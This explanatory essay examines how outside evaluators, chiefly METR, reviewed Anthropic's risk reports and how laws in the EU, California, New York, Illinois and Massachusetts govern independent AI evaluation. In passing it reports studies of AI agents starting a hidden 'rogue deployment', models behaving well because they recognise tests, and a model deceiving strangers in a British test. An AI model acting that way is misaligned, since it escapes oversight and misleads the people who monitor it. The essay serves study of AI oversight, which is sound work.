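*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the broader access that METR later received. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

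METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

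That agreement offers limited comfort. If a model is judged safe because it cannot do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds once a model can. The conclusion also depends on measuring what models can do, which has become harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged, partly from Anthropic's information, that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 was also one of the two main models in the August report.

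By September METR was relying even more on Anthropic. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) mainly used what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Evaluators seem to depend more on developers' tests as models become too capable for the evaluators' own tests to measure.

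Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used its veto to block a review, but readers would never have heard of a review that it blocked. The arrangement has the same weakness as a drug company's freedom not to publish a failed trial.

### What deeper access changed

METR's review of another section of the August report, on automated research, had a very different basis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were on site from 12 August to 29 October and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. That comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

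METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, covers the danger that models might take over research or greatly accelerate it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

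Part of the disagreement was about a single number, the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described it as significant but less than twofold. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

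METR also made its own estimate in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR mainly measured progress on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that it had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

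Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in progress. If the overall pace has doubled, AI by itself would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. With an overall figure of 1.3, AI's effect is about 1.2, and with an overall figure of 3 it is 2.6. Anthropic's August statement was about AI's effect rather than the overall pace, so METR's numbers are compatible with both the statement and its opposite, and support only the word "plausible".

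Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that the July models had met it. Still, METR's review gave readers better warning of the announcement than the August report did.

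The October and November reviews are not a controlled test of how much deeper access contributed, since they dealt with different sections and METR put far more work into the second. With the private report alone, METR could have calculated the 1.97 and noticed that the public wording was too firm. It needed the interviews and internal data to estimate the acceleration itself and to judge how much of it came from AI. That evidence let METR compare its own answer with Anthropic's as well as criticise the company's argument.

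METR saw a great deal of evidence in November, more than in the pilot, but it could publish little of it, whereas Anthropic had redacted little in the pilot. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this had happened and publish a table of the kinds of evidence it had and had not been able to discuss. It acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

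That makes the quality of METR's judgement crucial, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team could read the same private material and make its own estimate without seeing METR's. This would show whether the estimate depends on who interprets the evidence, though it would not replicate the research. If the two teams estimated 1.3 and 3, for example, the difference would be more informative than either figure.

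Anthropic also controlled what METR reviewed. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed this. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

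### Testing models inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR did not start from a developer's report for this assessment. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

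METR assessed whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It drew on its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, and an exercise in which an embedded team looked for weaknesses at Anthropic. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

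This was closer to independent replication than any of the reviews, because METR chose the question and tested the relevant models itself. But it still relied on the companies for facts about their safeguards, and testing four companies' models in one month doesn't amount to testing the same claim four times.

METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report. It calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required approval for certain reports. The companies could still redact private information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the project without public notice before approving the release of its information. Four companies took part to the end, but readers cannot tell whether others started and withdrew. Announcing the participants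 at the start would solve this, just as registering a clinical trial makes it harder to hide.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out poorly supported claims is ordinary caution, but discouraging comparisons is a bigger problem because other developers' models are often the best available controls, as they were in UK AISI's hacking tests.

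### The new terms

On 15 October 2026, five days before the light review of misalignment came out, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let outsiders examine the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

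Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms of publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gives up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

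These terms are much better than those of the October review, but it is less clear that they would have changed the November one. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the November review, which suggests that older terms still applied. That would make sense for work that began in August. But even under the new terms, Anthropic might argue that some of the missing evidence falls under model architecture, since much of it concerned progress in algorithms. The first heavily contested redaction under the new terms will show how narrow the categories are.

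Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

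The point about authority is correct, since a bank examiner represents a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges allows, because it has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a pressure that even an honest evaluator can face.

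### How much assurance each exercise gave

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such exercises by how much confidence they can justify. At AAL-1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, so the scale is not wholly independent of the organisation being assessed here.

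The placements below are approximate, and some exercises have features of more than one level.

| Exercise | Main evidence | METR's own work | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Private report, data samples, interviews | Earlier measurements | AAL-1 |
| Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Private report and other material | Task measurements, early test results | AAL-1 |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey results and other private material | Earlier evaluations | AAL-1 |
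| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | New tests of internal models | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's scores and answers | A few tests in ten working days | AAL-1 |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Private report only | None | AAL-1 at most |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Interviews and extensive internal data | Own estimate of acceleration | AAL-2 for this one question |

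METR could not have ruled out deliberate deception in any of the exercises. In November it could compare interviews with data, which makes a false story harder to maintain, but the data still came from Anthropic.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a different scale, with three levels of access to the model. At AL1, evaluators can send the model messages and read its replies, with little further information. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information. At AL3, evaluators can study all of the internals and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access to the model helps reduce false passes. METR had AL1's access to Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, but information closer to AL2's. The two scales measure different things, since a team could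 have comprehensive knowledge of a company without ever looking inside its models. METR's ten working days were fairly generous by recent standards, as two outside organisations had less than a week each to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Like METR, an FDA reviewer works from the developer's evidence, but the reviewer has the complete data and can redo the company's analysis. METR did something similar on a small scale when it found the miscounted survey answer and calculated the 1.97. Deeper access has brought METR closer to knowing the evidence as well as an FDA reviewer does, but it hasn't given METR any more power over the product. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company withholds required records, whereas METR could only report that Anthropic had dropped the check on its computing power.

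### Reading the argument or repeating the tests

For some safety claims, a second team has nothing obvious to repeat. In the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of harm, and that its list of threats is sufficient. It gives four grounds for thinking it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Another team could rerun only some of this work, and could not repeat Anthropic's experience with earlier models.

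How the grounds fit together can matter more than any one of them. Suppose that someone starts by giving hidden misalignment a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each of the four grounds is three times as likely to turn up if the model is sound. If the grounds are independent, the odds fall to

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/324,

or a chance of about 0.3%. If the alignment tests turn out to be worthless, the chance rises to 0.9%. But if all four share a weakness, and together are worth only as much as one, it is nearly 8%. Repeating the alignment tests could reveal the smaller problem. Only someone who examines the whole argument is likely to notice the larger one.

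Review is also the only practical way to check some facts about a company. To check whether a year of Anthropic's research had gone twice as fast, METR could look at the records and question the people who did the work, but it could not repeat the research itself.

However, a reviewer inherits the developer's blind spots. If a model behaved well because it recognised the tests, the unredacted results will look as good as the redacted ones. In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with the report's main conclusion, but a reviewer who could never detect a serious error would have the same record. METR's many criticisms of individual claims show that it is not simply approving what it reads, but not how often it would catch a wrong conclusion.

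Reviews therefore need a positive control as much as tests do. A developer could give reviewers several reports, including one about a model with a known serious flaw, written in good faith by staff who had not been told about the flaw. If the reviewers agreed that this model was low risk too, their agreement with the other reports would be much weaker evidence that those models are low risk. The exercise would be expensive, but a developer could start with a single claim instead of a 186-page report.

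Review and replication work best in sequence, because reviewers can identify which tests are worth repeating. In the pilot, METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence its conclusion depended on. METR identified that evidence quite well in its later reviews. In March 2026 the weak point was the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which evaluators could measure by planting a flaw and seeing whether the tests detect it. In October it was the claim that the models' abilities were limited, and testing that claim calls for new tasks hard enough to find the limit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement at Anthropic that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

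Charnock and colleagues note that independent replication requires stable access to the same model even after the developer has replaced it. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared in October and November, after Anthropic had moved on to newer models. Years from now, reviewers can still read the evidence about Mythos 5, but they can retest the model only if Anthropic keeps it running.

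## What laws and company policies require of outside evaluators

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. Outsiders would be in a stronger position if companies had bound themselves to admit them or were legally required to. But rules for developers can require very different things. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish what it did and found. Under an audit rule, an outsider checks that the developer ran the tests its own policy called for. Under a testing rule, outsiders examine the model by methods they choose, and under a replication rule they repeat the developer's own test. Most of the rules in force require only disclosure or an audit.

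### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks, and twelve companies did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Two of their 65 criteria concern replication by outsiders, one for tests of dangerous capabilities and one for tests of safeguards. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partly and with few details, and 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps.

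| Company | Replication of capability tests | Replication of safeguard tests | Outside vetting of capability test plans | External audit or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
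| G42 | 0% | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even the higher scores do not reflect firm promises. Stelling and colleagues say that Anthropic and OpenAI keep discretion over whether outsiders replicate their capability tests. Anthropic scored 50% for safeguards because it committed to sharing its evaluation materials publicly, which would help others repeat the tests but does not oblige the company to find anyone to do so. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of safeguards if the company decides that it is necessary and that "high quality third-party testing is available".

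Companies are more willing to promise external audits than replication of their capability tests, with average scores of 29% and 12%. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scores 90% for promising annual external audits and seeking outside advice, but 0% for replicating capability tests. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses.) Anthropic's framework promised an outside review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that brief would notice if Anthropic skipped a required test, but would have no reason to assess the test's quality.

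In SaferAI's study, the two replication criteria together make up only 2.25% of a company's total score. All twelve companies score 0% on a related criterion, which is whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These grades are for documents, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored low but let government testers examine unreleased models. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear.

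Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August xAI said only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it adopted in May 2025. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it published its reasons at length. Its October 2026 decision to give up its veto over METR's findings also came too late for the study. That change would presumably have earned Anthropic the first score above zero for non-interference if the company had written it into the framework.

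### Europe's testing rule and its exceptions

The European Union comes closest to requiring independent tests. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

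Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators assess its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

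The exemption for similar models is sensible in principle, and resembles FDA's acceptance of evidence from related drugs. But the developer makes the comparison, so if a test missed a danger in the older model, the newer one may escape outside scrutiny too. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is more troubling, because it weakens the rule where evaluators are scarce, and they are likely to be scarcest for the riskiest subjects, such as biological weapons. It also gives companies little reason to help increase the number of evaluators, since they avoid evaluation when none are available.

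The code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but it does not require outsiders to repeat the developer's own tests. A successful reproduction by a third party is one way to meet the requirement. Another is to give the test code and data to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, which could then rerun the tests itself. Under the act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model when a company's information is insufficient, or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. This combination of data, expertise and authority is the closest AI law comes to FDA's position, at least on paper.

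European rules also apply to more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that American bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The European Union's rules include disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. A wider scope gives evaluators more to do and makes one team less likely to have all the necessary expertise.

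### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, and it could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

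In July 2025 the bill's sponsor announced a broader version based on the "trust, but verify" approach of a working group of experts convened by the governor (Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). It would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits before passing the bill, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million a year. Verification now rests chiefly on the state's power to punish a company for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

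The fine for a violation can be up to 1 million dollars, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The penalty may also discourage the promises that SaferAI looked for, because a developer risks a fine if it commits to having its tests replicated and fails to arrange this, but not if it says only that it "may consider" replication. State officials can influence this through their guidance and the cases they bring. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to have effects well beyond the state.

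New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, but it does not require outside evaluation. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. This exclusion is reasonable, because without it developers would have an incentive to avoid tests that might provoke deception. But the definition is narrow, and Mythos 5's conduct in the British test in July 2026 would probably fall outside it, because the model deceived strangers instead of Anthropic and nobody was hurt.

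Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to do so. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the audits focus on whether developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law demands. OpenAI would like other states to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of state policy, compared the audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. The comparison overstates what the audit checks, because a car inspector tests the lights directly, whereas an auditor of procedures may only confirm that a developer has safety guidelines and followed them.

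### Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate bill

Massachusetts could become the first American state to require independent assessments of the models themselves. On 24 July 2026, the state Senate passed an economic development bill that includes rules for advanced AI, now in Section 164. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush dated 23 July, details the duties.

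A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it sells and any internal models that are materially more capable. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. An auditor would check the developer's compliance with most of its other duties once a year, as in Illinois. Separately, at least one independent evaluator would produce:

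- its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk, taking into account what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what safeguards exist;
- an assessment of how far the models can automate AI research, and whether this makes other risks greater or harder to monitor;
- a critique of the developer's latest risk report, including its completeness, its methods, its redactions and any claims with which the evaluator disagrees.

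Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, describes this as a requirement to test the most capable models, but the amendment's wording is looser. Evaluators would have a right of access to those models, to unredacted documents and to reasonable answers to their questions, but they could choose their own methods. A team could comply by reading documents and conducting interviews, as METR did in several of its reviews, provided that it described its method in the report. Another team could use the same rights to run new tests or replicate the developer's, but the amendment would not require either.

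The developer could forbid evaluators to copy documents or take notes, and could require them to work on its premises. Such restrictions make sense for material about weapons, but they would also make it hard for anyone else to check the evaluators' work, since the evaluators might leave without the data behind their conclusions.

The bill's rules on publication are stronger. The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it, and the developer could redact it only on the grounds the bill allows. A developer therefore could not withhold an unfavourable report, whereas Anthropic had the right to withhold METR's October 2026 review of misalignment.

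Developers would have to undergo an evaluation at least every 120 days and engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. A developer that published reports every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because one would fall due between each pair of reports. One that published every 120 days would need only three, so the rule would give developers a reason to report more often.

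No evaluation has to come before a release. Suppose that evaluators visit every 120 days and that a model is the developer's newest for 70 days, roughly the interval between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and its successor. If the release date has nothing to do with the visits, the chance that no visit falls within those 70 days is

(120 − 70) ÷ 120 ≈ 42%.

Access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones, would reduce this problem, since evaluators might have examined the model before it went on sale. But Ryan reports that the state could not use their findings to halt development. An unfavorable evaluation would put pressure on the developer through publicity, customers, investors and perhaps the courts.

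The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any AI provisions. A House amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, had proposed a chapter on frontier AI, but it was left out. Six legislators have been negotiating a common text since 30 July. According to Mendelsohn, the bill lapses unless both chambers approve a final version by 5 January 2027, and as of 3 December the talks were still stuck. Michael Rodrigues, who chairs the Senate's budget committee, was optimistic, but Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House's, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills under negotiation.

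The delay has already made the amendment's start date for evaluations outdated. They would begin on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Depending on how a court read "first qualifies", a bill signed in January could require evaluations that were already due. The negotiators would be wise to change the date.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in the role they would give evaluators.

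| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Main question for replication |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | What evaluators would measure a model against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Who produces the evidence for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Whether the evaluators repeat tests or mainly observe |

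The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with two more supporters from each party (Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). That version had "Independent Evaluation" in its full name and would have required the largest developers to undergo independent third-party audits (Trahan's office, *What They're Saying*). Without binding standards, an auditor can only hold a company to the company's own standards, which can be undemanding, as the SaferAI scores show.

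Only the MONITOR Act would require permission for every advanced model, as drug law does for drugs. A regulator that can withhold permission can demand better evidence, but the FDA approves drugs based on companies' own trials, and an AI regulator might likewise rely on developers' own tests. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be best placed to repeat a test because they would work beside the people who ran it. But as government employees, they would be open to the kind of political pressure that has recently affected the federal testing centre. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, and a leading developer might release half a dozen new models in that time.

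### Who chooses, pays and accredits the evaluator

An evaluator can be formally independent and still have good reasons to please the developer. The Massachusetts amendment forbids "financial, operational or management dependence", but it lets the developer choose the evaluator and pay it at market rates if no other money is available. Payment cannot depend on the findings, but whether the developer hires the evaluator again could, and with three or four evaluations a year, that decision would come up often. Evaluators would have to certify their independence to the attorney general and list their funding and their other recent work for the developer, which would at least make the dependence visible.

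Choice matters even without any pressure. Suppose that three honest evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and that their errors are unrelated. If a neutral body picks one of them, the chance of a wrong clearance is 20%. If the developer could learn all three opinions informally and hire the most favourable team, the chance would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Most developers could not learn that much in advance, but once evaluators have published a few reports, everyone can see which ones are strict. Publication, though otherwise useful, would therefore make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator.

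*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee their work and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which is partly meant to sustain new firms entering the market. The federation prefers accredited private auditors under government oversight partly because it expects two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode neutral technical oversight by the agencies themselves. The cases concern how far courts defer to agencies and how freely a president can dismiss agency leaders.

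The memo somewhat overstates the need when it says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on developers' own evaluations or on vendors they select, since British and American government testers also examine models. Its comparison with medicines is also inexact, because drug companies choose and pay the people who run their trials, although they cannot approve their own products. Having a neutral party assign evaluators would be stricter than drug law on this point, and stricter than ordinary financial auditing, in which companies usually hire their own auditors.

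Some of the best evidence for neutral assignment comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had a second team re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. A pollution reading also has a correct value that another team can measure, which is often untrue of a judgement about AI risk. Still, the experiment suggests that repeating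 a random sample of evaluations, rather than all of them, could keep evaluators honest.

The weak point of the federation's plan is that joining is voluntary. Careful companies would probably join, but the ones that most need a strict auditor could stay out. A law could fix this by requiring developers to use evaluators from the clearinghouse. The Massachusetts amendment offers a partial substitute, in which the attorney general would arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provided money. Once that funding existed, developers could no longer pay evaluators themselves, although they would still choose them.

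The attorney general would also set qualification standards and explore licensing, and could publish ratings of evaluators. The ratings could draw on an evaluator's rigour, its record of finding real problems and feedback from developers. Developers know a great deal about whether an evaluator is competent, but they have an obvious motive to mark down a strict one, so their opinions should carry little weight unless someone can check them. A record of finding problems is also an imperfect measure, because an evaluator that examines only sound models will find none. A fairer test for a licence would be to give every applicant the same set of models, some with planted flaws.

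An independent assessment is not necessarily useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. An effective system would therefore need consequences that a company cannot avoid by pointing to a certificate. The center's example of failure is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

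*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also by the Center for Democracy and Technology, surveys current plans. It says that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A neutral clearinghouse would not help with that, because if every accredited firm used the same poor test, the developer's choice of firm would make no difference.

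### Whether there are enough evaluators

Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), made the shortage of evaluators their main objection to an earlier Massachusetts bill, which required an annual audit but not the more frequent evaluations. They wrote that there is no credible or standardised system for such audits, and no widely recognised certificates, licences or oversight for auditors. They argued that compulsory audits would therefore produce inconsistent results and become "process for process's sake". They want Massachusetts to follow Virginia and Connecticut in first studying whether independent verification is feasible. Virginia's study covers whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what a state scheme would cost, and whether an agency could license and supervise the verifiers.

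In their letter, the associations also warn about the burden on small businesses and start-ups. This is unpersuasive, because the bill's audit duty applied only to large frontier developers. Their complaint about missing standards is much better founded. Three weeks later, the Senate's amendment gave the attorney general several of the tasks that the associations wanted the state to complete beforehand, including setting standards and looking into licences. But it allowed a year for this, so evaluators might have to start work before the state had defined a qualified evaluator.

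Waiting for the profession to mature is a problem because few people will train for work that nobody is required to buy. It would be better to enact the duty now, publish interim standards within a few months, and start with one or two risks that already have experienced evaluators. Public money could help train more evaluators. New York announced a centre at Binghamton University in November 2026 that will test AI systems independently and train researchers, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

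The number of people needed may be smaller than the objection implies. METR's most thorough review of Anthropic, on automated research, took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Suppose each evaluation covered four subjects in similar depth, three times a year, at six developers. That comes to

28 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 2,016

weeks of work, or about 44 people working 46 weeks a year. The companies themselves could hire that many people easily. The difficulty is that evaluators need rare skills, for which developers pay very well, and must not have close ties to the firms they examine. METR had to keep one member of its team from working unchecked after Anthropic offered that person a job. In a field this small, a rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer, or hoped to, might leave almost nobody. Disclosure, a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company it has examined, and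 a second reader for conflicted work are more realistic. Legislators have only begun to consider such problems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that they were "still learning about the pitfalls".

OpenAI objects to the Massachusetts plan for different reasons. It argues that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators fear, and that different rules in different states cause confusion. Fowler likened the evaluations to taking an engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The amendment would let companies release models without waiting for an evaluation, which weakens the argument about delay. Evaluations would still take some staff time, and a cautious company might choose to hold a model back until its evaluator had finished.

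The complaint about inconsistency is stronger, because several states could require similar reports on different dates and in different formats. States could solve much of this problem by accepting one another's evaluations. A developer that met the Massachusetts standard would already have done most of what Illinois requires, so the practical question is whether the strictest rule is worth its cost.

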